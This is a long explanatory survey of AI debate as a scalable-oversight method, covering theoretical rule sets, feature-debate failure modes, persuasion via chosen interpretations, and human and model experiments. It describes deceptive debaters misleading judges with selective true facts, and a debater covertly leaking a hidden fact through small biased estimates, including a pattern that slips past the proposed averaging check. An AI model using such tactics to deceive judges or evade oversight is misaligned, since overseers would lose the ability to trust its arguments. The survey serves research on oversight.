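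4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. At the end, a human judges the last subclaim, and Alice gains or loses in the same way. Bob loses whatever she gains in steps 3 to 5.

Alice can also win a small prize at the start, and her chance of winning it rises the more Bob's first probability favours her answer.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to pick one to dispute, and Alice would win nine debates out of ten. Under the newer rules, Bob can say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten she is right and loses 0.9 the other time. She gains nothing on average, so Bob doesn't need to find the flaw.

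*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares an obfuscated argument to a program with all its logic in one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but neither Alice, the programmer, nor Bob, the reviewer, can say where. Bob can still give it a low probability of working. An honest Alice would have to add enough tests that the program looks likely to work even if Bob doubts any one of them.

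The guarantee depends on this kind of robustness, which the paper calls stability. A way of splitting up a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε,

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

A small ρ means that a few doubtful subclaims can't make the claim much less likely to be true. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each can be enough to make the claim certainly false.

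Without this condition, Bob could use the same reply against a true argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still call the main claim false and give each subclaim a 90% probability. Alice knows he is wrong, but she gains only 0.1 by proving it, or 0.01 if there are 100 subclaims. To compensate, the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so that Bob eventually loses more than he gained by his first lie. The prize for a correct answer at the start must then be small in comparison.

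Let d be the number of times Alice splits a claim, and p the share of questions that she answers correctly. An honest Alice can expect to gain at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, provided that her argument is ρ-stable and she can answer every subclaim that might come up. For any strategy she might use, honest or not, there is also a Bob who keeps her average gain to at most

p/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly as often as she can. The second guarantee holds even if her argument is unstable, so instability can cause the rules to reject true answers but doesn't make lying pay.

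The first version of this theorem, published in June 2025, was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version defines stability by the error in each subclaim taken separately, as above.

The corrected proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't give trainers a way to produce him. The proof starts with a Bob who guesses blindly and adjusts his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. A limited number of adjustments is enough, so Bob doesn't need vastly more computing power than Alice. But each adjustment requires the true answers, which trainers don't know. Bob's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims.

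Bob's best probabilities depend on what Alice does, so the guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. To get close to this in training, developers would have to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice might still gain by lying on some of them. When a reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't, Irving replied that the method needs Bob to know what Alice knows.

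Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train debaters this way on questions about long reading passages. Both debaters started from the same one-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. They settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, rather than learning to be truthful. Guan and Hou think the cause is a mismatch between the equilibrium and what this kind of training can find, and that the model's size alone doesn't explain the failure. The experiment can't clearly separate these two explanations, because the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability even before training.

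### Making fragile arguments lose

Li and colleagues replace Bob's probabilities with random checks. Their rules are simpler and work for the same kinds of question.

1. Alice answers the question, splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. These answers must support her claim.
2. Bob works out how fragile the argument is. If it is more fragile than the rules allow, Alice loses.
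3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to that subclaim in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the subclaim they have reached. Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If her claim is false, at most half of the papers really do, so she must be lying about at least one-sixth of all the papers. These lies are among the two-thirds that she listed as supporting her. If Bob picks one paper at random from her list, the chance that it is one of the lies is at least

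(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

He doesn't have to know which papers are bad or even suspect any of them.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support her. If one of those 50 doesn't, she has no majority. A random check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the lie, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. Under the rules, Alice loses for relying on an argument that a single false claim can defeat, whether or not the argument is true.

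With 99 papers, the chance of catching a lie depends on how large a majority Alice claims.

| Papers Alice says support her | Lies she needs if her claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Fragility (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | at least 50 | at least 51% | 2.0 |
| 80 | at least 31 | at least 39% | 2.6 |
| 66 | at least 17 | at least 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | at least 6 | at least 11% | 9.2 |
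| 50 | at least 1 | at least 2% | 50 |

If the limit on ρ is 4, Alice has to claim at least 66 papers. She can still lie, but she now has to lie about at least 17 of them to reach a false conclusion, whereas one hidden error was enough in an obfuscated argument.

The measure of fragility in the last column is called fractional block sensitivity, and it works for any way of combining subclaims. A block is a set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if all their answers changed. Each subclaim i gets a weight tᵢ of zero or more, and the weights in every block must add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total weight. In the example with 66 papers, a block must contain at least 17 of them, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

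Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her lies would reverse it, so her lies form a block. The weights tᵢ in that block add up to at least 1, so Bob picks a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. This ρ is the same number as in the definition of stability.

### What a random check costs

The debate ends on a lie only if Bob picks a lie in every round, so with d rounds the chance of catching Alice is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that lower bound is 1 in 64, and running the debate 191 times would catch a false answer with a probability of at least 95%. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom level would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 claims.

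This advantage disappears if each claim depends on all 99 of its subclaims being true. In that case ρ is 99, and Bob's chance of catching a single hidden error falls to 1 in 970,299.

These rules make honesty a dominant strategy for both sides. If Alice's answer and all her subclaims are true, she wins whichever ones Bob picks. If her answer is false, Bob's random choices have the same minimum chance of exposing it whatever she does, so he doesn't need to adapt to her strategy. He can also know less than she does, as long as he understands how the argument fits together. This improves considerably on prover-estimator debate, where Bob has to learn probabilities that suit a particular Alice.

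The random choices also make a large supply of lies much less useful to the deceiver, because whether a lie survives depends on choices Bob makes after Alice has committed to her answers. If no false answer has more than a 5% chance of surviving 191 debates, a deceiver who has considered a million false answers still has at most a 5% chance. This holds only if the human judges the final subclaims correctly.

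No other rules can do much better under the same assumptions. Li and colleagues prove that if ρ is at least 4 at every step of a three-round argument, being right 95% of the time requires knowing the human judgement on at least 58 subclaims. In general, an argument of d rounds requires at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgements for an error rate of ε. This count includes judgements that Bob predicts himself, so if the humans are asked fewer questions, he has to predict more of the answers.

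The proof considers a checker that can see the whole argument and has help from an honest Bob. However the checker chooses which subclaims to look at, there is some set of final subclaims that it rarely looks at and that would reverse the conclusion if their answers changed. A checker that makes m queries has at most an m/ρ^d chance of looking at any subclaim in this set. If it looks at none of them, it can't tell the true case from the false one.

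### True answers that these rules reject

Under the fragility rule, Alice can lose even though she is right. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her, her answer is correct but she can't defend it by counting papers. She needs only one robust argument, so she might look for one that doesn't depend on the count, such as experimental evidence. If every argument she can find is fragile, she has to give up a true answer or hope that the designers allow a higher ρ and run many more debates.

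Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, because one false step can ruin a proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could settle mathematical subclaims with proofs that a computer checks, and argue only about the rest. That would not help with the contract, where one comma can matter but people have to judge what it means. Doubly-efficient debate can handle the contract if Alice can write out the reasons for every passage.

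In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the theory but wrote that it shouldn't much change people's minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was telling a certain kind of honest argument from dishonest ones that look the same, and prover-estimator debate rejects both. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes this as returning no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens on many important questions.

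Nobody knows how often obfuscated arguments would arise in debates. Barnes thought it plausible that they are harder to construct than the 2020 recipe suggests, and that the honest debaters in the physics experiments could have built more robust arguments from independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving also expect robust arguments where there is enough independent evidence, but they doubt whether a human judge can tell that the evidence is independent. For example, three studies that use the same faulty data may look independent but provide little more evidence than one.

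A model may know some things that it can't support with a usable argument. Barnes mentions translation learned without examples of translated text. A model could become good at this by picking up patterns in two languages, yet be unable to give a short, robust argument that its translation of a particular sentence is correct. All three sets of rules require Alice to give reasons that a person could check piece by piece, so they can't reward her for being right about such a sentence.

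The lower bound also depends on treating human judgement as a black box, which gives answers without showing how it reached them. Computer scientists know much more powerful methods for when they can inspect the judging procedure. One such method lets a single untrusted prover convince a weak checker of any true answer in PSPACE, without an opponent, but it requires the checker's exact rules. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could write down such rules for human judgement.

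However, human judgement has some structure. A person who finds one study sound will usually say the same about a near copy of it. The lower bound ignores such regularities, because its proof may change the answers to any set of final subclaims, even if the resulting pattern would be odd for a real person. Rules that used these regularities, or Bob's knowledge of the subject, might accept more fragile arguments with fewer resources. The random checks use only his understanding of how the argument fits together. Barnes hopes for something of this kind, a way to recognise arguments in which the debaters would notice any flaw, as mathematicians often can with a proposed lemma.

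In the model behind the random checks, the human's judgment of a final subclaim also counts as the truth. If people predictably get some subclaims wrong, Alice can use those to build a robust argument for a false answer. The human will then side with Alice on every subclaim Bob checks, no matter how many he checks.

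## Misleading a judge with true statements

Even if the judge makes no such mistakes and the honest debater exposes every false statement, the deceiver can still choose which true statements to make. In the holiday debate, Bob could praise Bali's warm sea and cheap hotels without mentioning that January is the rainy season. Alice can bring up the rain, but only if she has a turn to spare.

Kovařík and Carey study this situation with a simplified game called feature debate, in which debaters can only reveal facts. The answer is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a bridge is safe, and it depends on some of the facts. In each round, each debater reveals one fact. After N rounds, the judge has seen 2N facts and makes a final estimate. If the debaters Alice and Bob answered 0.8 and 0.2 and the judge's estimate is 0.7, Alice is off by 0.1 and Bob by 0.5, so Alice gains the difference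 of 0.4 and Bob loses it.

The model leaves out lies because a debater wouldn't gain from them. The judge can check one fact per debate, so if Bob misstated a fact, Alice could point to it, and the judge would check it and penalise him. The judge also reasons correctly from the facts, except for treating them as if they had come up by chance, although the debaters picked them.

### When the debate is one round too short

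If the answer depends on at most N facts, a debate of N rounds promotes the truth. The honest debater has N turns, enough to reveal every relevant fact, so the judge's estimate is exactly right whatever the deceiver reveals.

With N + 1 relevant facts, the debate can fail completely. Suppose the earlier bridge, which is safe only if every bolt is sound, has 31 bolts instead of forty. All 31 are sound, so the correct answer is 1. In 30 rounds, the honest debater can show the judge all but one of them, and the deceiver won't reveal the last. The judge's estimate is then the probability that the last bolt is sound. If the judge believes that 90% of such bolts are sound, the estimate is 0.9, which is nearly right. But if the judge believes that almost none are, and that each bolt's condition is independent of the others, the estimate is close to 0 and the error is close to 1, the largest possible.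 Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair.

For some questions, the judge learns nothing about the answer until they have seen every fact. Suppose the judge wants to know whether the number of cracked bolts is odd or even, and each bolt is equally likely to be cracked or sound. Seeing 30 of the 31 bolts doesn't help. Both debaters do best to answer 0.5, but the correct answer is always 0 or 1, so the debate's answer is off by 0.5 however many bolts are cracked.

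A small change to this example makes the judge swing back and forth. Suppose there are ten bolts, and the judge thinks each has a 1% chance of being cracked. Before the debate, the judge gives a 9% probability that an odd number of bolts are cracked. Learning of one cracked bolt raises this to 92%, a second lowers it to 7%, and a third raises it to 93%. The judge is confident every time, because another cracked bolt always seems unlikely. The passport argument in the holiday debate followed the same pattern.

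Kovařík and Carey call these debates unstable because the outcome can stay uncertain until the end. If only 1% of bolts crack, a judge who knows this will rarely see a bridge with several cracked bolts. But they point out that unstable debates might become normal if the judge is biased, for example by expecting 1% of bolts to be cracked when half of them are.

The stalling tactic described earlier, which Kovařík and Carey call distracting evidence, can use up turns the honest debater needs. Suppose a bridge's safety depends on 20 bolts and the debate lasts 30 rounds, which leaves the honest debater ten spare turns. The deceiver then reveals that the river has washed away the ground under one of the supports, which would make most bridges unsafe. This bridge is safe because of six unusual features of its foundations, and the honest debater needs six turns to reveal them. A second distraction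 of the same size brings the total to 32 turns, two more than the honest debater has. The guarantee for N rounds still holds, but the N facts must include every surprising problem a deceiver could raise and everything needed to answer it.

The number of relevant facts matters less if most of them have little effect on the answer. Suppose the first fact can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, the third by at most 1/8, and so on without end. Even if debaters can reveal only one binary digit of a fact at a time, as in Kovařík and Carey's example, 100 rounds are enough to bring the answer to within 0.001 of the truth. The bridge is different because any one of its 31 bolts can change the answer from 1 to 0.

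Trainers can detect some of these failures by changing who speaks last. If the judge ends at 0.3 with one order and at 0.7 with the other, every answer in between is an equally good choice for the debaters. At least one of those answers must be wrong by 0.2 or more, whatever the true answer is. Kovařík and Carey conclude that a debate whose result depends heavily on the order is probably far from promoting the truth. But a result can be wrong even when the order makes no difference, as in the debate about 31 bolts, where the judge ends at the same wrong estimate in either order.

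### A few striking facts against many weaker ones

Many practical decisions come down to weighing reasons for and against, as when someone chooses a car. Kovařík and Carey model this as a debate with independent evidence, in which the strength of one fact doesn't depend on which others the judge has seen. The strength of a fact as evidence for a claim is

log [P(fact | the claim is true) / P(fact | the claim is false)].

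The judge starts with some log-odds for the claim, meaning the logarithm of the odds that it is true, and adds the strength of each fact. Log-odds of 0 mean the claim is as likely to be true as false. Because the strengths add up, each debater should reveal the strongest facts on its own side.

Suppose a drug works, and the judge begins with no opinion either way. Twenty small trials favour the drug, each worth 0.5 in log-odds, which means that its result is about 1.6 times as likely if the drug works. Three striking failures count against the drug, each worth 2, or about 7.4 times as likely if it doesn't work. All the evidence together gives

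20 × 0.5 − 3 × 2 = +4,

so a judge who saw everything would be 98% confident that the drug works. With three arguments each, the judge instead ends at

3 × 0.5 − 3 × 2 = −4.5,

and is 99% confident that it doesn't. Nobody has said anything false.

| Arguments per side | Judge's final log-odds | Judge's probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 3 | −4.5 | 1% |
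| 6 | −3 | 5% |
| 12 | 0 | 50% |
| 13 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 20 | +4 | 98% |

The truthful debater needs 13 arguments to come out ahead. The deceiver runs out of useful facts after its third argument and fills its remaining turns with irrelevant ones. If the debate ends before the thirteenth round, the judge would do at least as well without it. Reversing the order of speakers doesn't help the judge detect the problem here either, because the arguments add up to the same total in any order.

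A deceiver who can choose which answer to defend will look for a false one with a few striking facts in its favour. In a short debate, the strength of the best few pieces of evidence against that answer matters, but the total amount doesn't.

The honest debater can select facts too, which limits the damage when striking facts are about as common on both sides. Suppose there are 1,000 independent facts whose strengths are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.125 in favour of the truth and a standard deviation of 0.5. Together they add up to overwhelming evidence for the truth, about +125. If each side reveals its three strongest facts, the judge ends at about +0.75 on average, or 68% confidence in the truth. A million facts would give the same average, because a longer list gives both sides stronger facts and the gains cancel out. The deceiver usually can't win such a debate, but can keep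 the judge from learning how one-sided the evidence is.

If both debaters reveal their strongest facts first, the judge can estimate how much evidence remains unseen. By the fourth round of the drug debate, the deceiver has only irrelevant facts left, while the honest side's fourth trial is as strong as its first. A judge who notices this can ask for more rounds. But a deceiver who knows the debate will last four rounds can open with the irrelevant fact and save a striking one for the end without changing the final sum.

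Alice would do better if she could summarise, for example by saying that 20 independent trials favour the drug and challenging Bob to name one that doesn't. Feature debate forbids such general claims, and Kovařík and Carey think allowing them is critical to the success of real debates. But allowing them also lets Bob lie again, by making false summaries, so Alice's protection against selective evidence depends on how well she can refute his.

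### When competition brings out the facts

The judge in feature debate errs partly because it forgets that the debaters choose what to reveal. A more suspicious judge might learn from what they leave out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the conventional belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when the decision-maker can verify what they provide.

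A suspicious decision-maker may not even need competition to learn the truth. Suppose a used car can have up to three faults, and the seller can prove how many it has but doesn't have to. The buyer knows that the seller wants a high price, and assumes that anyone who stays silent is selling a car with three faults. Any seller whose car has fewer than three faults then does better by proving the number. Only sellers of cars with three faults have no reason to speak, so the buyer learns the truth every time.

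This works only if the buyer knows what the seller could have disclosed. Someone who has never heard of a gearbox won't notice that the seller didn't mention it. The judge in an AI debate is often in this position, because the debaters know facts the judge has never thought of. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the decision-maker is poorly informed or unsophisticated, competition doesn't generally solve the problem.

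Competition between interested parties can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for suspicion and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. For adversarial litigation, Wikipedia's article *Paul Milgrom* gives the conditions that two equally informed parties both have access to verifiable evidence, and that one of them prefers the decision even a naive judge would make with full information. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in other settings decision-makers need both competition and a sophisticated scepticism.

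Two copies of one model in a zero-sum debate come close to meeting these conditions, because they know much the same things and whatever hurts one helps the other. But the naive judge also has to receive the full information, which a short debate doesn't allow. The honest side of the drug debate would present all 20 trials if it could, but it has only three turns.

Scepticism can help in a short debate if the judge knows how the evidence is distributed. In the drug debate, the deceiver would win less than 0.1% of the time under Heckett and Conitzer's random ranking of sets of arguments, because the honest side can form 1,140 different sets of three facts and the deceiver only one. Suppose instead that the truth has three facts worth 4 each, and the falsehood has 20 worth 0.5 each. The total evidence still favours the truth, by 12 to 10, and an ordinary three-round debate would get the answer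 right. But because the random ranking counts facts without weighing them, it would choose the falsehood more than 99.9% of the time.

### Choosing an interpretation after seeing the facts

In all these examples the judge knows what each fact implies. Debaters can also argue about what the facts mean, so a deceiver can choose among interpretations as well as facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who can't hide or change any data but can propose an interpretation after seeing it. Their audience adopts whichever proposed interpretation makes the data most probable.

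In one example, an investor wants to predict whether an entrepreneur's next company will succeed. The entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. In truth, all the companies had the same unknown chance of success, and before seeing the record, the investor thought every value of that chance was equally likely. The correct forecast is then 57%. A persuader who wants the investor to put money in says the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. This raises the forecast to 80%.

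The false interpretation also fits the record better. Under the true one, this exact record had a probability of 1.7%, the same as any other order of two failures and three successes. Under the false one, it had a probability of 8.3%, because a low chance of success can explain the failures and a separate, high chance can explain the successes. An investor who compares the two will favor the false interpretation by a factor of five.

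Persuaders can't make an audience believe just anything, though. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the data under any interpretation is

P(data) = P(data | state) × prior(state) / posterior(state),

where a state is a possible truth about the world, such as a fund being a good investment. P(data | state) can't exceed 1, so P(data) is at most the prior divided by the posterior. If an investor thinks that 20% of funds are good, an interpretation that raises this belief to 50% for a particular fund can fit the data with a probability of at most 40%. The more an interpretation changes someone's mind, the worse its best possible fit.

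Under the same limit, a truth-teller provides little protection. The true interpretation gives the entrepreneur's record a probability of only one in 60, so if the investor will consider any interpretation, a persuader can make some success rates up to 60 times as plausible as they were at the start. An interpretation that concentrates all the investor's belief on the highest sixtieth of the range of success rates can raise the forecast to 99% and still fit the record as well as the true one does.

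Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that the truth-teller does better by replacing the true interpretation with a false one that leads to the same correct forecast of 57%. The false interpretation fits 29 times as well because it makes the record look far less accidental than it was, and the persuader can then raise the forecast only to 76%. This is awkward for debate, where an honest debater is supposed to use arguments it believes are sound. If the true explanation is that much of the data is noise, a deceiver with a neater story has an advantage.

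When persuaders with opposite aims compete, the investor's forecast returns to 50%, where it stood before the investor saw any data. If one persuader's interpretation fits the data imperfectly, a rival can offer one that fits better. The interpretation that survives is that this record was bound to happen however good the entrepreneur was, which fits perfectly and gives the investor no reason to change the forecast. So the investor learns nothing from five companies' worth of evidence, but isn't misled in either direction. Adding more persuaders can also destroy an equilibrium in which the audience held correct beliefs.

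Extra rounds help in feature debate because each new fact has a fixed meaning. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that persuaders cannot mislead when there is enough data with only one accepted meaning, but that more data open to interpretation gives them more ways to mislead. A longer business record, for example, has more points at which someone could say that the entrepreneur changed.

An opponent in a debate could weaken this tactic by pointing out that the change could have come at any of four places in the record, and that the persuader chose the one that fit best after seeing the results. Averaged over all four, the record has a probability of 3.8%, so the claim that something changed fits only 2.3 times as well as the truth, not five times. The audience in the basic model can't use this objection because its members don't think of interpretations themselves, and they ignore both the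 persuader's motives and the persuader's freedom to choose after the fact. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results are qualitatively the same when audiences are more suspicious of biased persuaders or average over the interpretations they hear.

Persuaders also do worse when they must say the same thing to people who start with different beliefs. In one example, a broker wants two investors to buy a fund that had high returns last year. One investor initially thinks the fund has a 20% chance of being good and the other 40%, and they would interpret the returns differently without the broker's help. The broker can persuade each of them privately, but no public message persuades both. This suggests that a varied panel of judges who all see the same debate might be harder to mislead than a single judge whose beliefs the debaters have learned.

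### Winning honestly while pursuing another aim

Even when the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater may have used the debate to influence the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who argues this wins. But the debater picks evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although the judge never asked about the cause.

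A debater can choose which true evidence to present whenever a true answer has more than one acceptable proof. Suppose a bridge has 40 cracked bolts, 30 on the east side and 10 on the west, and any one of them proves that the bridge is unsafe. A debater who searched at random would present an eastern bolt three times out of four. A debater who wanted to draw attention to the firm that built the west side could present a western bolt every time, and the verdict would still be correct.

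Holland and colleagues prove a formal version for doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice states a probability for each uncertain step and Bob can dispute it. The judge can only estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules must tolerate small errors. Alice can use that tolerance to signal whether a hidden fact is true, by adding a small amount Δ to each of her honest estimates if it is and subtracting Δ if it is not.

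As before, let K measure how sensitive the final answer is to errors in single judgements, and let d be 150K, rounded up. If Δ is less than 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the underlying computation answers "yes". Over T steps, the transcript reveals an amount of information about the hidden fact that is at least proportional to

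h × min(1, Δ²T),

where h is the initial uncertainty about that fact, measured in bits. Each step reveals very little, but the information accumulates as the debate gets longer. The proof requires that no step is almost certain to turn out one way, because Alice would then have little room to adjust her estimate.

The leak is slow. When K is 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after roughly 5.8 million steps. That is far too long for a conversation, though doubly-efficient debate is meant for very long computations. The theorem also measures how much a reader could learn from the transcript, not whether the judge comes to believe something false. The hint about maintenance is a more worrying kind of influence, but the theorem doesn't measure how well such hints work.

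Holland and colleagues partly fix this by letting Bob challenge a run of W steps at once. The judge re-estimates each step's probability and checks whether Alice's figures are off in the same direction on average. Averaging cancels most of the honest sampling error but leaves a constant bias. With this check, Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time if she is unbiased and defending a true answer, and at most 1/150 of the time if she uses a bias of 1/(d√W) or more.

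A run of 256 steps is long enough to catch a bias of 1/(16d), the level below which Alice could previously act with almost no risk. Settling a dispute over one step already takes tens of millions of samples when the samples are human judgements, and checking the whole run takes about 560 times as many. To catch a bias ten times smaller, the judge would have to check a run 100 times as long.

Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied, and a small change to that strategy would get around it. Alice could raise her estimates on odd-numbered steps and lower them on even-numbered ones if the hidden fact is true, and do the reverse if it is false. Her biases would cancel out over the run, so the check would not detect them, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the fact.

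## Experiments in which one side defends the truth

In assigned debates, where one side has to defend the true answer and the other a false one, the judge's accuracy equals the honest debater's win rate. The AI debaters in the experiments below were instructed to win but had not been trained on judges' verdicts.

An accuracy of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how the judge would have done without the debate. Some experimenters therefore also have the judge answer alone. Others use consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. They usually give the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every adviser would be right 50% of the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that assigning the wrong answer this often probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

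### Stories the judge hasn't read

Much of the early evidence comes from reading comprehension. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for either the right or a wrong answer to a question. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look through the story and choose between two answers. They did best when they saw the short passages that the writers had picked out but not the writers' arguments. The passages helped them find the evidence, while the arguments had no clear effect.

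The writers hadn't seen each other's work, so they couldn't rebut each other's arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a written reply to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and the selected passages, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% when they read the replies too. The differences weren't statistically significant.

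In both experiments the judges could look at the story themselves. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes a later experiment with questions from the same collection, in which judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, acted as debaters and judges. The software marked genuine quotations, so a debater couldn't invent one. Most judges began at close to 50% confidence because they didn't know the story.

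Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds and revealed less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies. An opponent helped mainly by producing evidence that a dishonest adviser would have left out. Judges had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong.

The debates that judges got wrong suggest that the honest side could have done better. In 46% of them, the honest debater hadn't made good use of important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could refute the other. The judges weren't told to punish lies as severely as possible, but they usually ruled against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. At least one debater arguing for the truth lied on purpose, apparently thinking it would help.

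More skill would help the dishonest side too, and the experimenters accept that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so having an opponent made no clear difference. GPT-4 was bad at lying, since judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. An honest AI debater may therefore win many debates simply because current models, which developers have trained to be honest, lie badly.

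### When the judge can see the whole problem

If the judge can't see the story a question is about, a debater can help by quoting it. It is harder to help a judge who has all the information but doesn't reason well enough to use it. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations on nine sets of questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

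When only the debaters could read an article, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was with neither the article nor a debate. No judge did as well with a debate as it did when it could read the article.

Debate still beat consultancy on questions about mathematics, programming, logic, science and general knowledge, where judges saw everything the debaters saw, but it had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

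Kenton and colleagues read 24 of the debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other 12 used questions written to tempt people into common misconceptions. Six of these questions had ambiguous wording, and the dishonest debater won by reading the question in a way that suited its answer. A debater assigned a false answer can therefore still choose how to interpret an ambiguous question.

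Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when an opponent helps a weak judge. One model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it thinks the solution is right and why. A weaker model, which also sees the problem and the solution, then gives a verdict. The baseline is a consultancy, in which the first model defends its own solution without a critic.

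They scored verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models, although for one of those three the gain was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no clear difference for the other two pairs. Where the critic helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for it.

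The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked claims less often once the critic had spoken. Because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more. The wrong solutions were also honest mistakes. The first model could have written any of countless wrong programs, but it was trying to solve the problem, so it wasn't looking for one that the judge would approve.

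Later replies made little difference in either experiment. Elasky and colleagues found that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one. These results fit poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on long exchanges that narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it. Untrained models may be unable to use the extra rounds effectively, or the questions may be too simple to need them.

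### Stronger judges and stronger debaters

How well debate works may depend on how far the debaters' abilities exceed the judge's. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Elo, the rating system used in chess, to score models as judges and as debaters, and compared those scores with a rating of each model's general ability. On questions designed to tempt people into misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but were no better at defeating a judge when they debated. Results were similar for reading comprehension and logic puzzles. On another set of reading questions, ability made little difference in either role.

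Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points above the judge's. In the Elo system, a player with that advantage is expected to win about 91% of games. The estimate is far higher than those for the three other oversight games they studied, which range from 9.4% to 13.5%, but it is extrapolated from fitted lines, not measured. Engels and colleagues also note that debaters may argue better for some answers than for others, whether or not those answers are true. This matters a great deal here, but they treat it as outside the scope of their work, and the estimate doesn't account for it.

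### Letting a debater choose its answer

Kenton and colleagues allowed for choice in their open debates, where one side defended the answer that the model gave when asked directly. They reused the debates with assigned answers rather than running new ones, and counted the side with the model's own answer as the "protagonist". The protagonist had the right answer for 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images. Open consultancy worked the same way but without an opponent.

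Judges agreed with the model's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. They were slightly less accurate with debate when the model had chosen correctly, but much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly, because the opponent was then defending the truth.

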